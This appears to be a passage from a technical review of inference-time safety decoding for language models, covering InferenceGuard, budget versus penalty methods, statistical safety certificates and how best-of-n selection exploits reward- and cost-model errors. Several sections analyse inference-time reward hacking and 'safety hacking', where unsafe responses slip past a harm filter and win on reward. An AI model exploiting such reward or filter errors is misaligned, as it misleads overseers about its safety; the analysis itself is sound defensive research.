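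Drawing more samples helped surprisingly little. With Alpaca, best-of-n found a response within the budget in 128 draws for only 58.57% of prompts. The first version reports 60.07% for 200 draws and 65.74% for 500, so about a third of prompts had no response within the budget even after 500 draws. The chance $q$ of a feasible draw evidently varies a great deal between prompts, since 29.47% of Alpaca's unsteered responses are within the budget and 128 draws would almost certainly include one if every prompt had the same chance.

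Budget-aware beam search had a safety rate of 58.89%, almost the same as best-of-n, so checking the cost along the way wasn't enough either. InferenceGuard with direct costs reached 88.14% with the same budget, sample count and block length. It differs mainly in its retry rule, which bans the tokens that failed, so most of InferenceGuard's advantage on Alpaca seems to come from that rule. The critic adds about six points. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that, for reasoning models, inserting a phrase succeeded after repeated sampling had failed.

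But discouraging repeated tokens did little without the budget. When Ji and colleagues added a similar rule to penalised beam search with $\lambda = 5$, the safety rate on Alpaca rose only from 50.19% to 50.6%, and with 256 samples it rose from 52.43% to 52.9%.

### Is the comparison with the penalty fair?

Penalised best-of-n and beam search never exceeded a 55.2% safety rate on Alpaca with any multiplier $\lambda$ between 0 and 10, even with 256 samples. Penalised best-of-n levelled off below the budget-aware version, which is odd because a large enough $\lambda$ should make their safety rates match on the same samples. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalised rule increasingly picks the candidate with the lowest cost, and that candidate is within the budget whenever any candidate is.

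The likely explanation is that the two rules used different costs. In the first version, penalised best-of-500 had an average cost of −1.27 and a safety rate of 52.17%. The budget-aware version had a higher average cost, 0.42, but also a higher safety rate, 65.74%. The unsteered model's average cost was only 1.33, although about 70% of its responses exceeded a limit of 10. These numbers are consistent if the average refers to the score of the finished response, which the penalty lowers, while the safety rate refers to costs added up during generation. If so, the penalised methods optimised a different quantity from the one used to evaluate safety, and the experiment doesn't show that a budget controls the same cost better than a penalty.

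(One pair of entries in the comparison of multipliers also looks like a copying error. For beam search on Beaver with $\lambda = 5$, both sample sizes repeat the budget-aware results, so the penalty appears to work much better at that value than at 2.5 or 10.)

Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different reward and cost models, support this caution. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, penalised and budget-aware best-of-n had safety rates of 81.29% and 80.89%, and the two versions of beam search were also close. The budget-aware versions still had higher rewards. InferenceGuard had a safety rate of 90.91%. ARGS guided by cost alone reached 94.0%, but with almost no reward.

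The same budget can also be stricter under one cost model than under another. On prompts from the HH-RLHF dataset, unsteered Vicuna-7B had a safety rate of 95% according to one cost model, and unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rate of 23.5% according to another. Llama is unlikely to be that much more harmful, so a budget of 10 is probably much stricter on the second cost model's scale. InferenceGuard raised the rates to about 99% for Vicuna and 98.45% for Llama. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, it raised Vicuna's rate from 48% to 96.67%, compared with 92.6% for budget-aware best-of-n.

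### Samples and block length

More samples made InferenceGuard safer on Alpaca. With 32-token blocks and a quarter of the beams kept, the safety rate was 90.0% with 64 samples, 96.3% with 128 and 97.0% with 256. The main experiments used the 128-sample setting but gave safety rates of 88.14% without the critic and 94.46% with it, so differences of a point or two between methods deserve little weight.

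Block length shifted the balance between reward and safety. With 128 samples and 32 beams kept, 16-token blocks gave a reward of 7.14 and a safety rate of 94.3%, while 64-token blocks gave 5.71 and 96.84%. Shorter blocks let the decoder select for reward more often. The highest safety rate in this comparison, 99.34%, came with a reward of 5.92, which is lower than the unsteered model's. (Ji and colleagues use the letter $d$ for both the budget and the block length. Their text says that this experiment varied the safety budget, but the settings and running times fit block lengths.)

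### An independent judge

To check whether InferenceGuard was merely satisfying its own cost model, Ji and colleagues had a separate language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, compare each method's responses with those of unsteered Alpaca. The table sets its verdicts beside the safety rates, with the rates for the three competing methods taken from the first version:

| Method | Safety rate | Harmlessness win rate |
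|---|---|---|
| InferenceGuard, critic | 94.46% | 76.8% |
| InferenceGuard, direct costs | 88.14% | 76.6% |
| Beam search, budget, 256 samples | 61.79% | 75.0% |
| Best-of-500, budget | 65.74% | 62.0% |
| Best-of-500, penalty | 52.17% | 60.6% |

InferenceGuard with the critic also had the highest win rate for helpfulness, 72%. Ji and colleagues conclude that the method is robust and doesn't overfit its cost model much. The verdicts support the claim that its responses are less harmful than Alpaca's, but give much less support to its large lead over budget-aware beam search, which shrinks from 33 points in the safety rate to less than two in the verdicts. The gap should shrink somewhat, because a method gains little on prompts that Alpaca already answers harmlessly. But that wouldn't reverse the order of two methods, and best-of-500 with a budget had a higher safety rate than beam search but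 a win rate for harmlessness 13 points lower, so staying within the learned budget is related to being judged harmless by another judge but clearly different from it.

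## What a claim of near-certain safety guarantees

In the first version of their paper, Ji and colleagues claim that InferenceGuard makes language models give safe responses "almost surely". They also report that about one in eleven of InferenceGuard's responses with Alpaca-7B exceeded the safety budget. Both statements can be true because the guarantee applies to the exact solution of an optimisation problem, while the safety rate comes from a search that only approximates that solution.

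### The theorem

Each finished response has a task cost that is never negative and is lower for more helpful responses, such as the highest possible reward minus $r$. If a response exhausts its budget, its cost is infinite instead. According to the theorem, if the policy with the lowest expected cost has a finite one, it stays within the budget with probability one and has the lowest expected task cost of all the policies that do so.

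Suppose a policy exhausts the budget with some probability $p > 0$. Its expected penalised cost is then at least $p \times \infty$, which is infinite however small $p$ is. A policy with a finite expected penalised cost must therefore have $p = 0$. For responses within the budget, the penalised cost equals the ordinary task cost, so minimising one also minimises the other.

The guarantee depends mainly on the expected cost being finite. With bounded task costs, the minimum expected cost is finite exactly when at least one policy always stays within the budget. If no such policy exists, every policy has infinite expected cost, so the objective gives a policy that fails 1% of the time the same value as one that always fails.

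### Finite penalties

A program can't work with an infinite penalty, so it uses a large number $M$. Let $\pi_s$ be a policy that always stays within the budget, with expected task cost $V$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the lowest expected penalised cost $J_M$. If step costs are never negative, an exhausted budget is still exhausted at the final step $T$, so every violation costs at least $\gamma^T M$. It follows that

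$$\gamma^T M \cdot P_{\pi^*}(\text{violation}) \;\le\; J_M(\pi^*) \;\le\; J_M(\pi_s) = V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P_{\pi^*}(\text{violation}) \le \frac{V}{\gamma^T M}.$$

The first inequality holds because task costs are never negative, and the second because $\pi^*$ is optimal. The last step holds because the safe policy never incurs the penalty. With $V = 5$, $M = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 1$, the optimal policy exceeds the budget at most 0.5% of the time. With Ji and colleagues' discount of 0.999 and 128 tokens, the bound is 0.57%.

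The optimal policy does even better in ordinary text generation, because the chosen tokens fully determine the response and the policy can pick the lowest-cost one. In the example, every violation has a cost of at least 1,000 and some safe response has a cost of at most 5, so the optimal policy never exceeds the budget.

The bound matters when chance also affects the outcome, for example when a model calls an outside tool with unpredictable results. Suppose declining to act costs 5, while acting costs 1 but exhausts the budget 0.3% of the time. With $M = 1{,}000$, acting has an expected cost of about 4, so the optimal policy acts, but with $M = 2{,}000$ it declines. Ji and colleagues define "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one". That fits this case, where the probability approaches one as $M$ grows, but in the theorem itself the probability is exactly one.

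A version of the bound also covers imperfect policies. If a policy's expected cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its violation probability is at most $(V + \varepsilon)/(\gamma^T M)$. This doesn't help InferenceGuard much, because its $\varepsilon$ grows with $M$. The search ranks the candidates in the same order for any large $M$, so it returns the same responses. Raising $M$ from a thousand to a million lowers the bound for the optimal policy from 0.5% to 0.0005%, but the search with the critic would still exceed the budget on 5.5% of the Alpaca prompts.

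### What the theorem assumes

Ji and colleagues assume that step costs are never negative, but cost models like theirs give harmless text negative scores, as the previous section noted. With negative costs, an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget at any step would still keep the total within the budget, but the optimal policy might miss better responses whose running cost exceeds the budget briefly and then falls back within it.

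A policy that always stays within the budget must also exist. This is plausible for most prompts, because the policy could simply write the same short refusal every time, as long as the cost model gives that refusal a low enough cost. But the theorem lets this policy write any string of tokens, and the decoder may never sample a safe one.

The assumption furthest from practice is that the policy is exactly optimal. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{577}$ responses of 128 tokens, but InferenceGuard samples at most 256 blocks in each of four rounds, including the retry. The theorem also uses the value of a partial response followed by its best possible continuation, whereas even a perfect critic would predict how the unsteered model would finish.

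Finally, the critic reads the language model's internal activations instead of the text. Ji and colleagues therefore assume that costs and transitions are the same whether the state is described by its text or by its activations. The assumption would fail if two texts with different costs produced identical activations. That seems unlikely, because the critic's input includes stored attention data for every earlier token. But the critic compresses these data heavily and can lose distinctions they contain.

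(The proof has a small technical flaw as well. It requires the penalised cost to be lower semi-continuous, which means that the cost at the boundary can't jump above the costs right next to it. Ji and colleagues charge the penalty when the remaining budget is exactly zero, which creates such a jump. Charging it only below zero would fix this, and would also allow a starting budget of zero, which their definition treats as already spent. The flaw has no practical effect, because a maximum length leaves finitely many responses and one of them must be the best.)

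### How a 91% safety rate fits the theorem

The safety rate of 91.04% in the first version came from the same cost model that the guarantee refers to, so errors in that model can't explain the other 8.96%. In those cases, the search ended without a response within the budget and returned one that exceeded it.

The 100% safety rate on Beaver-7B-v3 doesn't confirm the theorem either. The test set has 3,400 samples, and even 3,400 safe responses would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.09%, with 95% confidence. That is a good result for a safety-trained model, but it was measured on one set of prompts and doesn't establish that a response will be safe with probability one.

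Ji and colleagues wrote in their first abstract that their approach "ensures" safe responses, but in the revised abstract of June 2025 they wrote that it "aims to generate" them. They also added that the guarantee holds "w.r.t. the given cost model" and with large enough penalties, and they list the quality of the cost model as a limitation. In both abstracts, the guarantee applies to solving the optimisation problem, and in both versions of the paper they acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover how many samples the search needs. They leave jailbreaks to future work.

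The revised claim is much more accurate, but it still does not guarantee what a user would want, that harmful answers almost never appear. The search may fail to find the optimal policy, the cost model may misjudge harm, and real prompts may differ from the test prompts.

### Closing the gap between theorem and algorithm

Any decoder can close this gap by checking the finished response and returning a refusal if it fails the test, as the background section described, provided that the refusal is exempt from the test. This also works for an accumulated cost, and it doesn't depend on the penalty, the critic or the number of samples.

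The final check makes a plain filter as safe as InferenceGuard, as measured by the learned cost. A better search gives fewer refusals. If each decoder in Ji and colleagues' main experiments had abstained whenever its response exceeded the budget, the refusal rates would have been:

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One unsteered response | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Best-of-128, budget | 41.4% | 2.8% |
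| Beam search, budget | 41.1% | 2.6% |
| InferenceGuard, direct costs | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| InferenceGuard, critic | 5.5% | 0% |

Many prompts in this dataset ask for something harmful, so some of these refusals would be appropriate. Refusals would presumably be rarer on everyday prompts, but each would be more annoying.

The decoder must also finish the check before the user sees the text. A service that displays words as the model writes them would lose the guarantee, unless it checked each block against the remaining budget first. It might then have to stop halfway through an answer.

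### Learned cost, true harm and unfamiliar prompts

Abstention guarantees nothing about true harm. Suppose that 10% of the reference policy's responses are truly harmful, and that the cost test passes 5% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones. A decoder draws one response and returns it only if it passes. Of the responses it returns, the harmful share is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.6\%.$$

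All of these responses satisfy $c(x,y) \le \tau$, so the guarantee on the learned cost holds even though about one answer in 170 is harmful.

Now suppose attackers send prompts for which 60% of the reference policy's responses are harmful. Even if the cost model's error rates stay the same, the harmful share of the returned responses rises to 7.3%. In practice the error rates would probably rise too, since attackers look for prompts that the cost model handles badly. The limit on the learned cost holds for any prompt because the decoder checks the response itself, but a developer who measured a harm rate of 0.6% on test prompts can't assume the same rate for other prompts.

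### Guarantees about averages and distributions

Other methods guarantee different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* proposes HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a training method called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, calculate an upper limit on the risk of a decoder from a sample of its outputs. The table compares these with the guarantees described so far:

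| Guarantee | Source of randomness | Main assumptions | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure theorem | The response | An exactly optimal policy; some policy that always stays within the budget | Learned cost of every response |
| Final check with abstention | The response | The fixed refusal is acceptable | Learned cost of every answer returned |
| Expected-cost constraint | The prompt and the response | Training or calibration succeeds; deployment prompts follow the same distribution | Average learned cost |
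| HC-RLHF | The data used to train and test the model | Test data represent deployment | Average learned cost, with a chosen confidence |
| RAD | The prompt and the response | Training meets the constraint; the reference policy is safe enough | Share of responses above each cost level, relative to the reference policy |
| C-SafeGen | The calibration prompts and responses | Calibration data represent deployment | Average risk score, with a chosen confidence |

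Only the theorem and the final check limit individual responses.

### Testing a model before deployment

After training with separate reward and cost models, HC-RLHF runs a safety test on held-out data, and only a model that passes is deployed. The approach comes from Seldonian algorithms, which are designed to limit the probability of returning an unsafe solution. Rejecting a model resembles abstention, but applies to the whole model instead of a single response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* reports that HC-RLHF's models satisfied the constraint with high probability and were more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF's.

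Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows how such a test can work. If costs lie in a range of width $w$ and the developer scores $m$ independent test responses, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the true average cost is at most

$$\bar c + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 2,000 responses, costs between −20 and 20, and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.1. To pass with $\tau = 0$, the model would need a measured average cost of −1.1 or lower.

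The 95% refers to the testing procedure. A model whose true average cost exceeds the limit would pass at most 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that 95% of a passing model's responses are safe. With 10,000 test responses, the margin shrinks to 0.49. The example model from the background section, whose average cost is −0.6, would then usually pass, even though a tenth of its responses are dangerous.

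### Comparing whole distributions

RAD aims to rule out this kind of trade by requiring first-order stochastic dominance over the reference policy. In terms of cost, this means

$$P_{\pi}(c > t) \le P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(c > t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

For every level of harm, the trained policy must exceed that level no more often than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy always gives responses with cost 0. The policy that averages −0.6 has a lower average cost, but it fails the test at $t = 5$ because 10% of its responses exceed that level and none of the reference policy's do.

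Dominance also limits every spectral risk measure. These measures are weighted averages of the cost quantiles that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones, such as the average cost of the worst 5% of responses. Under dominance, no quantile of the trained policy's cost is higher than the matching quantile of the reference policy's, so no weighted average is higher either. RAD lets the developer choose the weights, which control how strongly training focuses on the worst responses.

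The limit is only as strict as the reference policy is safe. Unsteered Alpaca exceeded Ji and colleagues' budget on 70.5% of prompts, so a policy that dominates it could exceed that budget just as often. The constraint also applies to the distribution over all prompts, so a policy can become more harmful on some prompts if it becomes safer on others. RAD trains with sample estimates and a smoothed version of the constraint, so the finished model may not satisfy the constraint exactly. Still, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* reports that RAD's responses are less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, with competitive helpfulness.

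### C-SafeGen's certificate

C-SafeGen's decoder writes a response in short passages, which Kang and colleagues call claims. A claim usually ends at a full stop or a line break. After each claim, a guardrail model (a classifier for harmful content) scores the text so far. If the score indicates too much risk, the decoder deletes the latest claim and samples a new one. If it gets stuck, it perturbs the language model's stored attention data to produce more varied text.

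The risk score is one minus the guardrail's probability that the response is safe. To certify a decoder, a developer runs it on $N$ calibration prompts and calculates the average risk $\hat R$. One of the two upper limits that Kang and colleagues use is the value $b > \hat R$ that solves

$$\hat R \ln\frac{\hat R}{b} + (1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-b} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The other comes from the binomial distribution, and the certificate is the lower of the two. With $N = 1{,}000$, an average risk of 5% and $\delta = 0.01$, the certificate is about 7%.

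Kang and colleagues' proof supports the claim that, with probability $1 - \delta$ over the choice of calibration sample, the decoder's *average* risk is below the certificate. The theorem as printed seems to guarantee more, namely that each response has a risk below the certificate with probability $1 - \delta$. The proof doesn't support this stronger claim, because both inequalities it uses concern averages. Suppose $\delta = 0.01$, and one response in 20 has a risk score of 1 while the others have a score of 0. The average risk is 5% and the certificate is about 7%, but only 95% of responses have a risk below 7%, not 99%.

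A second theorem lets developers compare several decoder settings without invalidating the guarantee. If someone tests 20 settings at 99% confidence each and picks any that passes, the chance of approving at least one bad setting can be as high as 20%. Kang and colleagues therefore divide the allowed error probability $\delta$ among the settings. In their experiments with adversarial prompts, all the certified settings kept average risk below the chosen limit of 10%. The guardrail supplied both the decoder's safety check and the risk scores, so these results test the statistical method but don't measure how much harm the guardrail misses.

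They also say that the decoder, without the perturbation step, samples from the reference policy conditioned on the whole response passing the guardrail. This is false even under their assumption that an unsafe beginning always makes the whole response unsafe. Suppose the reference policy begins a response with A or B with equal probability, and both beginnings pass. After A the next claim always passes, while after B it passes 10% of the time. Of the reference policy's complete responses that pass, 91% begin with A. But the decoder keeps any beginning that passes and resamples only the next claim until one passes, so half of its responses begin with B.

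The mistake in the proof is in a sum over repeated attempts. If $v$ is the probability of drawing a particular acceptable claim and $u$ the probability of drawing an unacceptable one, resampling eventually produces that claim with probability $v + uv + u^2v + \dots = v/(1-u)$. The proof multiplies each term by an extra $1-u$ and gets $v$. The certificate is still valid because it depends only on the measured risk of the outputs. But the decoder returns more responses with risky beginnings than a filter on complete responses would, so an imperfect guardrail has more chances to miss something.

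Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of the guardrail and on deployment resembling calibration. The same statistics would work with human labels in place of the guardrail's scores. If people labelled 1,000 independently sampled responses and found none harmful, the certificate would show with 95% confidence that the decoder's true rate of responses those people would judge harmful is below 0.3%. That would address errors in the cost model directly, but only for prompts like those sampled.

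## How selection exploits errors in the reward and cost models

A reward model that is accurate on typical responses can still lead to bad choices in decoding, because the decoder selects an atypical response, the one with the highest of $n$ scores. That response may be very good, or its score may be too high, and drawing more candidates makes both more likely. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

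A separate cost model adds a second kind of error. If it passes an unsafe response by mistake, the decoder may select that response over the safe ones because it has a higher reward score.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly except at the very top. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. True quality equals $u$ up to 0.95 and is zero above that, where the high scores come only from features that fool the reward model. The best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, as in the earlier KL calculation, so its average true quality is

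$$\int_0^{0.95} u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

The average rises from 0.45 with one draw to a maximum of 0.62 with four, then falls to 0.43 with fourteen, which is worse than a single draw, and to 0.07 with fifty. The average $u$ rises steadily from 0.50 with one draw to 0.98 with fifty, so a developer who watches only the learned reward won't notice the decline.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the hacking threshold. If $r^*(u)$ is the average true quality of responses at level $u$, the threshold for best-of-n is the $n$ that solves

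$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

In the example this gives 3.9, which rounds to four draws.

They also claim that, for any bounded $r^*$, average quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so it can only rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. This holds when $r^*$ has a single peak or a single dip, but not in general. Suppose the only good responses are between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then returns a good response 30% of the time with one draw, 39% with two, 3% with 25 and 63% with 1,000, so average quality rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with $n$.

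The single-peak case is probably the usual one. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the reward model wrong only about its highest-scoring ones. Even when the errors affected just the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature had about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n at roughly 50 or more samples.

A more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Very small reward models were trained on comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, a larger reward model that stood in for true quality. Some runs included 25% label noise. In some of the runs, true reward rose and then fell. In others, the small model's scores disagreed with AlpacaRM's so consistently that it was best not to select at all.

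Their remedy, HedgeTune, solves the equation above on a calibration sample that has both learned and true scores to find the best $n$. It can tune the temperature of soft best-of-n similarly. The true scores may come from a stronger judge that takes too much compute to run on every request. The same setting applies to every prompt, although the threshold presumably varies between prompts.

HedgeTune can also tune Best-of-Poisson, a variant in which the number of draws is one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$. When learned scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.007 higher than that of the exponentially tilted policy with the same average learned reward. It still selects by the learned reward, so it also overoptimises if $\mu$ is too large.

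### How large the loss can be

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well a decoder can do with an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward over responses from the reference policy. A step in the proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that, in a bad case, best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least

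$$(1 - e^{-3})\sqrt{\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{32}} \approx 0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The loss grows with $n$ because larger samples are more likely to include rare responses, which can have large errors while adding little to the average. If a response has probability $3/n$, the reward model can overrate it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$ while keeping its average error within $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $n = 300$, the reward model can overrate a response by 0.5 if that response appears on average once in 100 draws. Best-of-300 has a 95% chance of drawing such a response at least once.

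A general inequality gives the same rate from above. For any policy $\pi$, the average size of the reward error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$, where

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

This quantity, the coverage coefficient, equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that are rare under it. For best-of-n without ties, it is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. KL divergence is much less sensitive to this concentration. Going from best-of-10 to best-of-1000 adds only about 4.5 to the KL bound but raises $C_\pi$ from about 5 to about 500.

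The remedy is therefore to penalise $C_\pi - 1$, the chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm is optimal and that its quality does not fall as $n$ grows. They call the approach pessimism because it assumes that the reward model's scores may be wrong for responses where there is little reason to trust them.

The $\sqrt{n}$ growth can't continue forever if the errors have a maximum size. If no score is off by more than $\delta$, best-of-n returns a response within $2\delta$ of the best one, however many responses it draws. Aminian and colleagues also derive a finite bound that depends on the largest error, but it is never tighter than this simple one. A reward model with a small average error may still have a very large maximum error, so the $2\delta$ bound can be too loose to help much. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*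 (Sriraman and Block, 2026) has since re-examined the case against best-of-n under different assumptions.

An experiment by Aminian and colleagues shows how much the quality of the reward model matters. They gave a small language model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and used another language model as the judge. When Beaver-7B, the reward model from Safe RLHF, selected the answers, judged quality fell at large $n$, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. They treated Beaver as the weak reward model and ArmoRM as the stronger one.

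### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the chi-squared penalty is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, including those that are unusually good. They say Huang and colleagues' method avoids the decline at large $n$ but, in most settings, struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$.

Their alternative, caution, lowers the scores of individual responses:

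1. Sample responses from the language model to a set of training prompts.
2. Run the reward model on them and record its internal activations at one layer.
3. Train a second, smaller network to predict those activations from the text.
4. At decoding time, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate's reward, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The second network predicts well on text like its training data and badly on other text, so a large error suggests that the text also differs from the reward model's training data. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching states it predicts badly.

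Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three reasoning benchmarks, where a response counts as good if its answer is correct. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$:

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
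| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline. The reported gains are 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy, but both are relative, and the second compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at 512 samples. With 512 samples for both, the gain is still large, at 9.6 percentage points.

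On the other two benchmarks, the decoder did best when it chose the most familiar response without using the reward model. Those results support the penalty, but they also show that this reward model added little on those benchmarks. On BigBench-Hard, the combined score still fell 7.5 points from its peak.

In a test on GSM8K at $n = 512$, accuracy was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's own activations, but never exceeded 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network. A more flexible second network predicted the reward model's activations better but was worse at detecting unusual responses, because it learned to predict their activations too.

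In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The solution also wasn't in the required answer format, so part of the gain may come from the penalty favouring responses in the usual format.

Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they didn't test it there. It may not, because the penalty targets unfamiliar text. If the reference policy often writes a certain kind of harmful answer, the second network will have been trained on many such answers, so they will receive little or no penalty.

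### Unsafe responses that pass the filter

The cost filter in constrained best-of-n is meant to remove harmful candidates before the decoder ranks the rest by reward. Wachi and colleagues show how these two steps can fail together. The filter passes some unsafe responses, which they call contamination, and the reward ranking may then place those responses above the safe ones, which they call amplification. Safety hacking occurs when the decoder returns an unsafe response that passed the filter. Abstaining never counts as safety hacking.

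In the previous section's example, a decoder that drew and filtered a single response gave a harmful answer about 1 time in 170. Suppose the same filter, with the same accuracy, now screens 100 candidates, and the reward model scores harmful responses above harmless ones. Each draw has a 0.5% chance of being harmful and passing the filter, so the decoder returns a harmful answer 39% of the time.

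In practice the scores of the two groups overlap. Let $\psi_S(t)$ be the probability that a single draw is truly safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above $t$, and let $\psi_U(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe response. For every $t$, the probability of safety hacking is at least

$$\big(1-\psi_S(t)\big)^n - \big(1-\psi_S(t)-\psi_U(t)\big)^n$$

and at most

$$1 - \big(1-\psi_U(t)\big)^n + \big(1-\psi_S(t)-\psi_U(t)\big)^n.$$

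The lower bound is the probability that at least one unsafe candidate that passed the filter scores above $t$ while no safe one does. The decoder must then return an unsafe response. The upper bound is one minus the probability that at least one safe candidate scores above $t$ while no unsafe one that passed the filter does. In that case the decoder must return a safe response, so safety hacking cannot occur. Both bounds hold for every $t$, so one can choose $t$ separately for each to make it as tight as possible.

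Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe response. If $t$ is the highest safe score, then $\psi_S(t) = 0$ and $\psi_U(t) = 0.01$, so the lower bound is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 0.63 at $n = 100$ and 0.99 at $n = 500$.

The probability of selecting an unsafe response depends on whether safe or unsafe responses reach the highest reward scores among those that pass the cost check. Suppose 5% of draws are safe responses that pass and score above some $t$, and 0.1% are unsafe responses that do the same. At $n = 100$, the probability of selecting an unsafe response is then at most 10%. If instead 0.1% are safe and 1% are unsafe, it is at least 57%.

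### When safety hacking becomes certain

As $n$ grows, the decoder looks further into the upper tail of the rewards. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches one if there are thresholds $t_n$ such that

$$n\,\psi_S(t_n) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad n\,\psi_U(t_n) \to \infty.$$

The two expressions are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe candidates that pass the filter and exceed the threshold. The condition therefore requires a rising threshold that eventually excludes the safe candidates but leaves more and more unsafe ones above it.

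A difference in the spread of the reward errors is enough to meet this condition. If overestimates have a Gaussian tail in both groups, with a larger standard deviation in the unsafe group, and true rewards are bounded, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This holds even if unsafe responses are rarer and have lower true rewards, because those disadvantages stay fixed while the gap between the two groups' largest errors keeps growing.

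Small average errors in both models don't prevent this. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, a safe one with learned reward 0 and an unsafe one with probability 0.001 and a slightly higher learned reward. If both pass the filter, the filter is correct on 99.9% of draws, and the average reward error can be arbitrarily small. Yet with about 3,000 draws, the decoder returns the unsafe response 95% of the time. In general, if the unsafe response has probability $p$, the decoder needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ draws to return it with probability $1-\delta$.

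If the condition holds for a share $\rho$ of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking eventually reaches at least $\rho$ as $n$ grows. A low average rate over prompts at small $n$ is therefore weak evidence of a low rate at large $n$.

A developer can check for the problem in advance by drawing many responses, labelling the high-scoring ones that pass the filter as safe or unsafe, and counting each kind above each reward level. If almost no safe responses remain above some level, but the expected number of unsafe ones there is at least one at the planned $n$, more sampling will make the decoder less safe. The check covers only the sample sizes and prompts used.

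### A simulation

Wachi and colleagues first simulated the effect with three kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Probability | Passes filter? | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.39 | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe | 0.01 | yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe | 0.60 | no | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws, while the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20.

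Among 8,192 draws, about 3,200 are safe and 80 are unsafe but pass the filter. The highest learned reward is typically about 1.5 in the safe group and 2.6 in the unsafe group, because the learned reward's errors are five times as large for unsafe draws.

Other runs confirmed that the spread of the errors was responsible. Choosing at random among the passing candidates kept the rate of safety hacking near its starting level, so drawing more unsafe candidates was not enough to raise it. When the errors had the same spread in the safe and unsafe groups, safety hacking disappeared by $n = 32$. When the errors in the unsafe group had a standard deviation of 0.6, the rate was 69.7% at 8,192 draws.

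### The language-model experiment

The main experiment used 714 test prompts from three public collections of harmful requests (JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench), plus 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each prompt, 228,608 in total. Llama Guard 3 filtered out responses to which it gave less than a 95% probability of being safe, and Beaver-7B ranked the rest.

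A separate classifier, built for the HarmBench benchmark, judged whether the selected responses were unsafe. Wachi and colleagues averaged over 100 random orderings of the candidates and counted only cases where at least one candidate passed the filter.

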